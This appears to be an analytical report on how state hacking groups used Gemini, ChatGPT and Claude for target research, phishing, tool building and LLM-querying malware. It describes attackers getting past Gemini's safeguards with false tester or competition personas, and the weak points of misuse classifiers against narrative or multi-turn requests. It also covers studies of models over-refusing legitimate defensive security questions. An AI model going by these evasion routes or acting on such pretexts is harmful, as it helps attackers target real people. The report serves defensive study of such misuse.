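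Gemini's records also had gaps, since they didn't cover hackers' use of other companies' models. Later in November, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that hackers had run largely through its model, Claude. In February 2026, GTIG again wrote about "productivity gains".

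## Late 2025: researching targets and writing phishing messages

In its February 2026 report, the Google Threat Intelligence Group described four hacking groups that used Gemini to research people or organisations they might attack. For two of them, it identified a phishing campaign that followed.

### From research to attack

UNC6418, which GTIG has not attributed to any country, used Gemini to look for sensitive account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw the group go after all of the same accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. (Some press reports misprint the group's name as UNC6148, which is a different group.)

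This case ties Gemini to an attack more firmly than any other in the report, because the group attacked the same accounts it had researched earlier. It still doesn't show that the group needed Gemini. GTIG did not say whether Gemini found any of the addresses or helped write the messages. If the addresses were on public web pages, the group could have found them with a search engine and run the same campaign slightly later.

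The Chinese group Temp.HEX used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on specific people, including some in Pakistan, and on how separatist organisations in various countries were structured and operated. GTIG "did not see direct targeting as a result of this research", but soon afterwards Temp.HEX included "similar targets in Pakistan" in a campaign.

So GTIG matched the kind of target but not the individuals. A group with standing orders to spy on certain circles in Pakistan would both research and attack them, even if the research had little to do with the attacks. The research may also have been useful in itself, since an intelligence agency might want a file on a separatist movement without planning to hack anyone in it. The Record's news article *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding* makes the link look firmer because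 it quotes GTIG on the similar targets but omits GTIG's statement that it saw no direct targeting.

GTIG did not name a later attack by either of the other two groups, Iran's APT42 and North Korea's UNC2970. The case for linking their questions to attacks depends on how closely the questions match the groups' usual methods.

### Inventing a reason to write

APT42 has a long record of impersonation. According to The Record, it has imitated media brands and sent phishing emails to Israeli journalists, cybersecurity professionals and computer science professors. To send such emails, the hackers need the target's address, a false identity and a pretext, which is an invented reason for getting in touch.

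In late 2025 the group used Gemini to research targets and write phishing messages. It searched for the official email addresses of specific organisations and researched potential business partners so that its approach would seem credible. For example, if a company has publicly said that it wants a distributor in Greece, its sales director won't be surprised to hear from one.

The group also gave Gemini a target's biography and used it to devise a persona or scenario likely to get a response. If a target were a retired diplomat who had written a book on water treaties and sat on a museum's board, the hackers could pose as a doctoral student who had read the book, the organiser of a conference on rivers, or a collector with something to donate. A person could think of these too, but a model can suggest a dozen in a few seconds, and the hackers can pick the one they can best maintain.

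GTIG found that APT42 used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages, and to explain phrases and references that its members didn't understand. The hackers have to understand a target's replies as well as write to them. If a diplomat jokes about an old television programme and a hacker posing as a student takes the joke seriously, the diplomat may become suspicious.

Members of UNC2970 usually pose as corporate recruiters offering jobs to people in the defence industry. The group used Gemini to look up major defence and cybersecurity companies and to map their technical job roles and salaries. These details matter because an engineer would probably notice if a recruiter offered an unusually low salary or described a job that doesn't exist in the field. GTIG thought the group was also looking for "soft targets", the people or organisations that would be easiest to compromise first.

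The Iranian group used Gemini to find a story that would suit one person, while the North Korean group used it to get the details of a familiar story right. GTIG's John Hultquist told The Record that both countries adopted AI early for social engineering, or manipulating people into helping an attacker. He said the countries were hard to compare because Chinese groups were developing more uses for AI agents.

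### Rapport-building phishing

GTIG uses the term "rapport-building phishing" for attacks in which the attackers exchange several believable messages with the target and win some trust before they send anything malicious. GTIG says a language model helps keep the conversation going.

In early September 2025, the Israel National Digital Agency (INDA) detected a campaign of this type, which it attributes to APT42 and calls SpearSpecter. INDA considered the campaign still active that November. According to The Hacker News (2025), the hackers targeted senior defence and government officials and also approached their family members.

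The hackers first study the target through social media, public databases and professional networks. They then impersonate someone from the target's circle and invent an occasion, such as an exclusive conference or an important meeting. eSecurity Planet's *Iranian Hackers Use SpearSpecter to Target Senior Government Leaders* describes how they make contact through WhatsApp and keep talking for days or weeks. They send a link or a document only after that. SecurityWeek reports that the last step depends on the target's value and the hackers' goals. Some targets get a fake login page, and others get a decoy document that installs malware called TameCat.

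The delay helps because a target who has spent a week discussing a conference programme with someone expects a link from them, but would be suspicious of one from a stranger. The early messages contain nothing malicious for a security filter to catch. The hackers can also use them to find out who is likely to cooperate, and drop the others before revealing a server or malware.

The last step doesn't have to involve malware. In June 2025, GTIG described a Russian state-sponsored group that impersonated the US State Department and built extensive rapport with academics and critics of Russia. The group then persuaded them to create and hand over an application-specific password, a code that gives a program access to an email account.

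The SpearSpecter campaign was under way when APT42 asked Gemini about personas and pretexts, and the questions fit its early steps well. But GTIG did not link the questions to the campaign, and APT42 was already using the method in 2021, when it wrote to one target for 37 days.

GTIG did not describe a model running a conversation with a target by itself in any of its four cases. The closest example it had reported from a state group was UNC1069's use of Gemini to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings, but the hackers still decided what to say and when.

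A Chinese case involving ChatGPT shows more of how hackers use AI to write phishing messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* describes UTA0388, a group that the security company Volexity tracked from June to August 2025. The group moved from simple phishing links to longer conversations in which it posed as senior researchers from made-up institutions. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of UTA0388 and another tracked group. In at least one case, someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages. This evidence links the account to an attack about as firmly as GTIG's evidence links UNC6418 to one, and OpenAI could also see the hackers drafting messages.

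The hackers usually asked for a short, polite email from an academic, industry or conference persona. They worked in English, Japanese, and simplified and traditional Chinese, and often asked for a different tone or for terms used in a particular region. They also looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to build a list of targets from web pages and write messages likely to interest each target. OpenAI could not confirm whether they did so. It concluded that they had mainly sought "incremental efficiency" in work they were already doing.

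### The warning signs that disappear

For years, defenders taught people to spot phishing messages by their bad grammar, awkward phrasing and cultural mistakes. These clues are useful when hackers write in a foreign language, because a real colleague would be unlikely to make such errors. They are also easy to teach because people don't need technical knowledge to notice them.

A language model can remove most of these clues at once. Besides correcting the grammar, it can match the tone and vocabulary of a ministry or a university department. A message to a Taiwanese academic that used mainland Chinese vocabulary might look odd even if every sentence were correct, and UTA0388's requests for regional terms would help it avoid that mistake. People who have learned to distrust bad writing may even find a well-written message reassuring.

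Fluent messages can still contain false or implausible facts. The hackers OpenAI banned chose their tone and vocabulary carefully but left implausible sample contact details in their signature blocks. A recipient could also check whether the institution exists, or ask why a government department is arranging a meeting over WhatsApp.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested how such details affect readers by asking 180 working adults in the United States to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written for each of them. The researchers gave the model four levels of information, starting with only the person's workplace, then adding their name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague's name and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that participants said they would open the link rose by 28%. Details that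 were wrong, vague or out of place had the opposite effect and made people suspicious.

As the detail increased, more of the participants who would not have clicked said they would delete the message, and fewer said they would report it. This could matter to an organisation under attack, whose security team may not learn about a campaign until somebody reports it. However, the participants knew every email was simulated phishing and only said what they would do, so the survey is better evidence about what makes a message convincing than about how many people would fall for one at work.

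### Does AI make phishing work better?

GTIG wrote that AI-written messages could make hackers' social engineering more effective, but it gave no success rates. Researchers have tested the claim by sending harmless phishing emails and counting how many recipients click.

In the best-known early experiment, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups. In the control group, which received an adapted spam email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with.

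The experiment can't establish that AI is as good as an expert, though it has often been taken to mean that. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for AI and experts could have differed by 20 percentage points without the experiment showing it. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored a message to each person. Outperforming a spam email is also weak evidence of skill. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), has the same 101 participants and rates, so it is not a second experiment.

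*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two larger trials that followed in 2025. Weinz and colleagues tested AI-written phishing in organisations of different sizes, with 36,699 participants. They recorded click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and AI sometimes did better than conventional phishing. Bethany and colleagues ran a study at a university with 9,129 participants and found that AI could match human writers at lateral phishing, which comes from an account inside the organisation. APT42 tries to tailor its emails to individual recipients, which neither study did.

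Czybik and colleagues ran an experiment on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of phishing training. They searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these people, AI models wrote a profile and then a personal email from a plausible sender, such as a conference organiser. Other employees received a generic email, either a survey invitation written by AI or a password warning written by a person. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

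The researchers reported that personalised AI emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones. But about 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people with no public information, who tended to click less, so the table groups recipients by how much the researchers found about them. It gives clicks as a share of delivered emails, which is why the total for personalised emails is slightly above the published 10.0%.

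| Public information found | Personalised, by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 7 of 92 (7.6%) | 3 of 91 (3.3%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 6 of 83 (7.2%) | 6 of 98 (6.1%) |
| Much | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 5 of 89 (5.6%) | 5 of 94 (5.3%) |
| Any of the above | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
| None | Not sent | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

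Among people about whom some information was public, personalised AI emails got clicks at a little under twice the rate of the two generic emails combined. Their advantage over the generic AI email alone was small enough that it could be due to chance. Of the 99 handwritten emails that arrived, 24 got a click (24.2%), so a person with seven minutes per target was still more than twice as effective as the AI.

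Each AI email took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents, far less than a handwritten one. The AI emails might also have done better in other conditions. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from the Berlin institute behind much of the work, says that the employees had received security training and a warning about the exercise, and that the researchers used only simple models on their own computers. The largest had 14 billion parameters, which is small. Czybik and colleagues treat the handwritten emails as an upper limit on what better models could achieve, but there is no clear reason why a model couldn't write a better email than a person can in seven minutes.

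These trials all tested single emails. The closest test of rapport-building is a study of romance scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) had 22 people chat for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was human, and the other was an AI system that made small typing mistakes, waited before answering and kept summaries of earlier days. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants agreed to the AI's request 46% of the time and to the human's 18% of the time, and they reported more trust in the AI.

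The group was small, so those percentages represent only about ten people and four people. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were not professional scammers. Participants also had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. Still, the result shows that a 2025 model could keep up a friendly deception for a week, even with people who briefly suspected it.

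Gressel and colleagues also ran 250 simulated romance-scam conversations through three tools that screen text for harmful content. The messages were friendly and contained no threats or requests for money, so the tools flagged only a few, and always for the wrong reason. APT42's messages about a conference would probably look just as innocent.

### Why spies' targets may respond differently

APT42 targets a small number of people for their positions. Many of them, such as senior officials and well-known academics, have long public records. In the Czybik experiment, the people with the most public information about them clicked least, and personalising the email made almost no difference to them. This might suggest that using AI to research people is least useful against spies' main targets.

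The models may have been the cause, however. When they had more material, they paraphrased more, kept fewer concrete details and matched the person's actual interests less closely. A stronger model, or a hacker who picks out the one useful fact in a biography, could avoid that. These people may instead have been more careful with email, but their slightly lower click rate on generic messages could easily have been due to chance.

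A 10% click rate would also be less useful to a spy than to a criminal. A criminal who sends 10,000 emails would get about 1,000 clicks, but a group that wants one particular official's inbox would probably fail with a single email. The group could try again under another identity, or approach a relative, if the first attempt didn't raise the alarm. AI could help by making each new identity easy to create, but no experiment has measured success over repeated attempts on the same person. Czybik and colleagues wrote that their emails might not match attacks that intelligence services prepare over weeks, and thought the method would appeal more to criminals seeking a large number of victims.

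The human writers in these experiments also differ from state hackers. They were phishing experts, while an Iranian hacker writing to an Israeli official may barely know the official's language. AI could improve an expert's email only slightly and still greatly improve the hacker's. To measure that, researchers would need to have the same hackers write to the same targets with and without AI. The nearest equivalent is in the 2024 experiment, where about 25 people received emails written by AI with human help, but the experiment didn't test emails the same writers wrote without AI.

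Such an experiment would be difficult to justify. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested how people perceive AI emails based on social media posts, but avoided measuring the emails' effect on the people whose posts were used because of "substantial ethical concerns". Francia and colleagues similarly chose a survey because a realistic test would have meant deceiving people at work with the names of their own colleagues. Real attacks could provide some of the missing evidence, but GTIG has not published how many of UNC6418's targets fell for the messages.

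## Late 2025: coding, vulnerability testing and troubleshooting

Hackers can look for a flaw in a target's software as well as trick someone into letting them in. In its February 2026 report, the Google Threat Intelligence Group described three Chinese groups and one Iranian group that used Gemini for technical work, such as analysing flaws, writing tools and fixing code. Google did not connect any of this work to a confirmed break-in.

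### Test plans for American targets

APT31, a Chinese group, posed as a security professional and had Gemini analyse software flaws and draft test plans for specific targets in the United States, which GTIG did not name.

The group was interested in websites and the servers behind them. It asked about remote code execution, which is running your own commands on someone else's machine, and about the results of tests for SQL injection. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a field on a website, such as a search box, and a badly written site passes them to its database. The group also asked how to get around web application firewalls, which many companies put in front of their sites to block suspicious requests.

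A person who scans a large website with automated tools may get a list of hundreds of possible flaws, many of them false alarms. Working out which ones are real and what to try next can take days. A model can sort the list in minutes and turn it into a plan.

GTIG described the activity as intelligence gathering and did not report that APT31 got into any of the targets. A test result may show only that the website rejected the input, and a plan may fail at its first step. The work falls between reconnaissance and exploitation in the attack lifecycle. But if the SQL injection results came from the targets' own websites, as GTIG's wording suggests, someone had already sent those sites test attacks, which a legitimate tester would do only with the owner's permission.

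GTIG wrote that a group had told Gemini to analyse bypass techniques against the US targets. The Record wrote that the group had asked Gemini to "trial out bypass techniques", which sounds as if Gemini ran the tests, but GTIG did not say that. The confusion may come from Hexstrike, an open-source tool that lets a model operate security-testing programs instead of just giving advice about them. In one case, APT31's cover story involved trying out Hexstrike, but GTIG did not make clear whether the group had connected Gemini to it. If it had, Gemini could have scanned a website, read the result and chosen the next scan with little human help. In May 2026, GTIG reported that a suspected Chinese group had deployed Hexstrike against a Japanese technology firm.

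### Building and fixing tools

UNC795, the Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week, sought help throughout its attacks. According to The Hacker News (2026), the group worked on scanners and web shells for web servers that run PHP, a language used by many websites. Hackers use scanners to find vulnerable servers, and web shells on servers they have already broken into. CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* attributes the group's frequent use of Gemini to North Korean hackers, apparently by mistake.

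UNC795 also used Gemini to work on a code auditor, a tool that has an AI model search a program's source code for flaws. Software companies use such tools to find flaws before attackers do. Google's AI agent Big Sleep, for example, has found previously unknown flaws in real software. A hacking group could run an auditor on the open-source software that its targets use, or on code it has stolen from them. If the auditor found a flaw that nobody had reported, the group could exploit it before the software's maker had a fix.

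It's unclear how far UNC795 got. GTIG wrote in one place that hackers were "attempting to create" such an auditor and in another that the group had used Gemini "to create" one, and it did not mention any flaws the tool had found. GTIG thought the project probably showed an interest in AI agents. It did not say whether UNC795 wanted an agent that would decide which files to read next and test suspected flaws, or a simpler auditor that would send each file to a model and collect the answers.

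CyberScoop noted that no state group in the report had automated large parts of an attack with Gemini, as Chinese hackers had with Anthropic's model. GTIG's John Hultquist told CyberScoop that spies might not want such automation if it made their operations easier to detect. A group that hopes to read a ministry's email for a year has more reason to avoid detection than to work quickly. The fully automated attack described in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) did leave noisy traces.

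The activity that GTIG linked less confidently to APT41 was more routine. Several times, the hackers gave Gemini the README of an open-source tool, the introduction developers publish with their code, and asked what the tool did and for examples of how to use it. They also had Gemini translate code between programming languages and help with problems as they came up. The Hacker News reports that they were debugging exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular flaw.

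GTIG wrote that this sped up the development and deployment of malicious tools. The README questions probably saved only minutes, or a little more for someone who reads English slowly. Help with an exploit could matter much more, because a faulty one may crash the target's software and alert the owner.

APT42 is better known for its correspondence with targets, but GTIG found that the Iranian group was also using Gemini to develop new malware and other tools. It had Gemini write and debug code, and it researched ways to exploit flaws. The Hacker News lists three projects:

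- a program to collect data from Google Maps in bulk
- a system for managing SIM cards
- research on a proof of concept, or demonstration code, for a flaw in WinRAR, a program that opens compressed files

An ordinary business might also want the first two, neither of which is malware. APT42 could have used the Maps program to find offices worth approaching, and the SIM cards to get phone numbers for false identities on WhatsApp, but The Hacker News did not say what either was for. The WinRAR research is closer to an attack, because the group could send a malicious compressed file to a target with an out-of-date copy of WinRAR.

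The table places the groups' requests on the attack lifecycle, judging by what each kind of help is normally good for.

| Group | Request | Stage it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| APT31 | Analysing flaws and test results; test plans | Reconnaissance and preparing for exploitation |
| UNC795 | Scanners for web servers | Reconnaissance |
| UNC795 | AI code auditor | Weaponisation |
| UNC795 | Web shells | Installation, command and control |
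| APT41 (likely) | Explaining tools; translating and fixing code | Mostly weaponisation |
| APT42 | Google Maps program | Probably reconnaissance |
| APT42 | SIM card system | Possibly delivery |
| APT42 | WinRAR research | Weaponisation and exploitation |

Most of this help is for work done before a break-in. But GTIG wrote that state hackers were using Gemini to enhance "all stages of their operations", including data theft, and it listed help with activity after a break-in among its consistent findings of the past year. Its accounts of the February cases include little detail to support these claims. UNC795's web shells come closest to an example, but a hacker can ask for a web shell without having broken into a server to put it on.

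GTIG's earlier reports were more specific, describing questions about installing an Outlook plug-in across a network and about using access tokens for Amazon's servers. GTIG may have had similar evidence for late 2025 and withheld it to avoid identifying a victim. But the evidence it published is much stronger for the hackers' preparation than for what they did after breaking in.

### The same question from a tester and a spy

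Suppose a water company is about to open a website where customers can pay their bills. It hires a security tester, who scans the site, gets a list of forty possible flaws and asks Gemini which to check first. If a spy who wants the customers' records scans the same site, gets the same list and asks the same question, the same answer would be most useful to both.

Security specialists call this a dual-use problem, because the same help serves both defence and attack. The tester has a contract and will report the flaws to the company, but Gemini can't verify this from the conversation, since the spy can claim to have a contract too. Google could recognise APT31's questions as espionage because it had linked the account to the group.

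One response is to pay less attention to what users say about themselves. Linder, Segal and colleagues gave three leading models two versions of a request to collect files likely to contain passwords and then erase the activity logs (*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, 2026). Both asked for the same actions, but one had an openly malicious introduction. All three models refused that version and complied with the other.

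Linder and colleagues propose that models judge the technical content of a request instead. A model would consider how much of an attack its answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do and how much expertise the answer would supply. It would weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make such requests. On their scale, finding common flaws in a piece of code contributes little to an attack, and writing a program to exploit them contributes much more. Also finding vulnerable targets and attacking them would complete nearly all of the attack.

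By this standard, a model could reasonably answer APT41's README questions, whoever asked them. APT31's test plans are harder to judge because they are closer to an attack, but testers need them too. Hackers can also divide an attack into many small requests that each contribute little. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend additional controls that analyze requests together. UNC795's regular sessions would give such controls many requests to analyze, although an honest programmer might use Gemini just as often.

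Stricter refusals also hinder defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2%, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for questions about analysing malware and 43.8% for those about making systems harder to attack.

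The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, for example by mentioning the competition, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers repeated the requests without these statements, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the difference wasn't just due to harder questions. The three models dated from 2024 and did not include Gemini, so current refusal rates may be quite different.

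In 2025, hackers got help from Gemini by pretending to be in such a competition. Steve Miller, who leads GTIG's work on AI threats, told The Hacker News that Gemini was getting better at recognising false identities. But if it does this by rejecting any claim to be a student or tester, it will also turn away real students and testers.

Another approach is to check who is asking. A week before GTIG's report, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trial that would give approved security workers more capable or permissive models. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company added tiers in April, with fewer restrictions for people who passed stricter checks. Some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate questions.

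This would help the water company's tester, who can prove their identity, but would do less to stop the spy, who could use the ordinary model or present false documents. Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, argued in SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) that guardrails and better customer checks were inexpensive and "could have prevented the reported abuse". He also argued that Google might be liable for damage the hackers caused. Checks might well have stopped careless users, but a state could probably get a few people past a chatbot's registration page, since North Korea already places thousands of workers in foreign companies under false identities.

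### What Google's safeguards can catch

Google says it limits misuse of Gemini by using classifiers that look for harmful activity, building protections into the model, and disabling accounts. GTIG wrote that the hackers' activities had triggered Gemini's safety responses, but UNC795 was the only group for which it explicitly said that Gemini did not comply with requests that broke its policies. GTIG did not describe those requests, so it is unclear whether they included the web shells. UNC795 kept using Gemini several days a week, presumably because it was still answering enough of the group's other questions.

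*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research that guided the classifiers now running in Gemini. The classifier, called a probe, is a small model that uses the numbers Gemini computes internally while processing a prompt to estimate whether the prompt is a request for help with a cyberattack. This takes little extra computation because Gemini has to compute the numbers anyway. When the probe is uncertain, a full language model can also check the prompt.

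The researchers say cyberattacks are particularly hard to screen for because harmful prompts closely resemble common defensive ones. The table gives error rates for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model doing the same job.

| Test prompts | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
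| Short, direct requests for attack help | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that emerge over several messages | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests that a model had worked into a narrative | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding prompts are direct requests for help with an attack. At these rates, the probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Google would be wrong nearly every time if it treated a flag as proof of bad intent. The researchers therefore counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they chose the probe's threshold.

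APT31's invented scenarios most resemble the prompts in the last row, which the probe missed most often. The comparison is loose, since the classifiers in Gemini may use different settings and APT31's requests may have been milder than the test prompts. But Kramár and colleagues also concluded that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

(For details of its safeguards, GTIG refers readers to a white paper that Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduces. It deals mainly with a different problem, in which attackers hide instructions for Gemini in an email or document that someone else asks it to read.)

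GTIG wrote that Google DeepMind had used the late-2025 cases to strengthen the classifiers and the model, so that Gemini could refuse to help with "these types of attacks moving forward". In May 2026, GTIG reported that another group, UNC2814, had recently tried the same approach, posing as a security expert to get Gemini's help finding flaws in routers and other devices. GTIG did not say how much help Gemini gave. Miller told The Hacker News that hackers' attempts to get around the safeguards "are not always successful", which implies that some are.

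### What disabling an account achieves

Google disabled the accounts and other assets it had linked to each of the four groups. GTIG did not say how many accounts Google disabled, when it did so or whether any of the groups came back.

Hackers who lose an account keep the help they have already received. If APT42 had finished its Google Maps program, the group could keep using it. The hackers could also switch to another company's model or open a new Gemini account, and by May 2026 GTIG was describing systems that registered accounts automatically.

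Still, losing an account is a nuisance, because the hackers need a new one that Google can't connect to their old account or known servers. This would disrupt UNC795 more than a group that uses Gemini once a month. Google's broader action against the hackers' campaigns may have hurt them more than losing their Gemini accounts.

Closing an account can also deprive Google of information. While the account is open, Google's analysts can see what the hackers are building and sometimes whom they plan to attack. They lose that view if the group returns through an account that Google doesn't recognise. But the longer they watch, the more help the group may get. UNC795's regular use suggests that it had access for at least a few weeks, though GTIG did not say when it first noticed the group.

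Google has more control over malware that calls Gemini directly. The four groups typed questions and used the answers themselves, so their finished tools didn't necessarily need Gemini to run. HONESTCUE, which GTIG first saw in September 2025 and has not linked to any known group, does need it. The program sends Gemini a fixed request for code and uses the reply to download and run another piece of malware. The request looks harmless on its own, so Gemini is unlikely to recognise it as malicious. HONESTCUE runs the code in the computer's memory, leaving no malicious file on the disk for antivirus software to find. Unlike PROMPTFLUX, HONESTCUE doesn't use Gemini to rewrite its own code. GTIG thought one person or a small group with limited skills was still testing it. Google can cut off such a program by disabling its Gemini key, as it did with PROMPTFLUX, unless the operators can supply a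 new key remotely. The operators of PROMPTSPY, an Android program that GTIG analysed in May 2026, can do this.

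## What the reports show about Russia

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report mentions Russia only in its summary and in a short passage on propaganda. In the summary, Google wrote that it would describe how "threat actors" from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia had used AI, but it named no Russian group in any of the hacking cases.

GTIG may have been referring only to that passage. It counts propagandists as threat actors too, so the summary could be accurate even if no Russian hackers had used Gemini. But the sentence just before it is about research, targeting and phishing, so a reader would expect a Russian example of those. GTIG may also have had one and chosen not to publish it.

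### Is UNC6418 Russian?

The obvious candidate is UNC6418, the unattributed group whose phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

Russia is at war with Ukraine, so its intelligence services have a strong motive for such a campaign. But other governments also want to know which weapons work in Ukraine and what Ukraine's allies plan to send. Spies from many countries, including Iran's APT42 and North Korea's UNC2970, target the defence sector. In 2024, GTIG saw North Korean groups ask Gemini about German defence organisations. Criminals also steal passwords from defence companies, and some hackers support Russia without working for it.

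To attribute UNC6418 to Russia, an analyst would want a technical link as well as the evidence from its targets, such as a server that a known Russian group had used before. If, for example, Russian state teams ran six in ten of the phishing campaigns against Ukrainian defence targets, an analyst who blamed Russia for every such campaign would be wrong four times in ten. Targets were better evidence for APT42 because few governments other than Iran's would spy on Iranian dissidents and former Iranian officials.

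GTIG does publish weak attributions. Two days after the February report, *Suspected Russian hackers deploy CANFAIL malware against Ukraine* (Paganini, 2026) described another group that GTIG had identified as "possibly linked" to Russian intelligence. GTIG did not make even that tentative a link for UNC6418, so it probably either had less evidence or preferred not to reveal what it had.

### Three groups in 2024

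The three Russian groups that GTIG saw using Gemini during 2024 were already making little use of it, and most of what they did "appeared benign".

One group asked Gemini for help with malware. It wanted to understand how a piece of public malware worked, add encryption to some code, and rewrite a publicly available malicious program in another programming language, perhaps to get it past antivirus products. GTIG did not say how much of this Gemini did, but the group was adapting other people's malware rather than asking for a new kind of attack.

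GTIG wrote that it was unclear why Russian hackers used Gemini so little, but suggested some possible reasons. They may have stayed off Western services to avoid monitoring. They may have used models from Russian companies, or run models on their own machines, which would give them full control. They may also have preferred other Western models.

There is some evidence that Russian groups used other Western models, since OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to one of them, APT28, by February 2024. But OpenAI publicised what the hackers had asked, which could have made Russian groups more careful for the rest of the year.

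Later evidence is consistent with this. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes a "Russian-aligned" espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, one of several operations using Claude that Anthropic disrupted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, so the campaign doesn't show what Russian groups were doing in 2024. "Russian-aligned" is also looser than the title of Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026), which names Russia itself.

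The evidence for privately run models comes from Russian propagandists, who asked Gemini about tools for building chatbots and for connecting software to language models. GTIG thought they might want to run AI on infrastructure they controlled. If Russian hackers ran AI this way, Google would see very little of their work.

### PROMPTSTEAL

In June 2025, GTIG found APT28 using new malware against Ukraine. GTIG calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team calls it LAMEHUG.

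The program poses as an image generator and guides the user through making pictures. In the background, it queries a language model for Windows commands that gather details about the computer and its network and copy documents from the user's folders into one place. It runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to a server the hackers control.

GTIG called this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. It found PROMPTFLUX in the same month, but that malware was still unfinished. Others may have used such malware earlier without GTIG seeing it.

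Ordinary malware contains its commands, so security products can look for them. PROMPTSTEAL gets its commands from the model only when it runs, and their wording may differ each time. But the program still contains its requests to the model in plain English, so an analyst who opens it can read what it is meant to steal. Its contact with an AI service could also reveal it, as with PROMPTFLUX.

A competent programmer could write the commands for stealing documents in a few minutes, so APT28 didn't need a model to do it. Using one also meant the theft could fail if the model made a mistake. The group may have been testing the method on real targets. GTIG found later versions of the program that disguised their code better and communicated differently with the hackers' server, so APT28 evidently thought it was worth improving. GTIG did not say how many computers the program infected or what it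 stole.

The model was Qwen2.5-Coder, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download it, but the version APT28 chose has 32 billion parameters, too many for most office computers to run well. PROMPTSTEAL instead reached it through Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. It probably used stolen access tokens, which would have made its requests appear to come from someone else's account. This suggests that APT28 wanted to hide its identity but was willing to use a Western service.

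Google could not have found PROMPTSTEAL in Gemini's records. In the same November 2025 report, GTIG listed North Korea, Iran and China as countries whose state hackers were still misusing Gemini, but did not list Russia. The state group with the most unusual use of AI in that report therefore came from a country that barely appeared in Gemini's records, and anyone who judged Russian hackers only by their Gemini prompts would have underestimated them.

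### Filler code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM

In May 2026, GTIG reported that Russian-linked hackers were attacking Ukrainian organisations with two more programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. Both contain large amounts of harmless code, which GTIG thinks the hackers generated with a language model to hide the malicious parts.

LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, contains 32 separate checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Someone inspecting a short malicious script can quickly see what it does, but if the same few lines sit among hundreds that appear to manage a computer's settings, people and automated scanners may mistake the whole script for an ordinary administrative tool.

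The evidence of AI use is stronger for CANFAIL than for LONGSTREAM. CANFAIL's code includes comments, apparently written by the model, saying that certain blocks are not used. A person trying to disguise malware would be unlikely to write such comments, but a model asked for unused code might, and the hackers evidently did not remove them. LONGSTREAM's filler is coherent but very repetitive. That fits a language model, though a simple program for generating junk code could also produce the 32 repetitions.

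Hackers have long padded malware with junk code, and GTIG classified the two programs as examples of an existing technique, "junk code insertion". AI makes the padding quicker to write and perhaps more believable. Defenders can't stop the malware by switching off an AI service, because the hackers needed AI only while writing the code.

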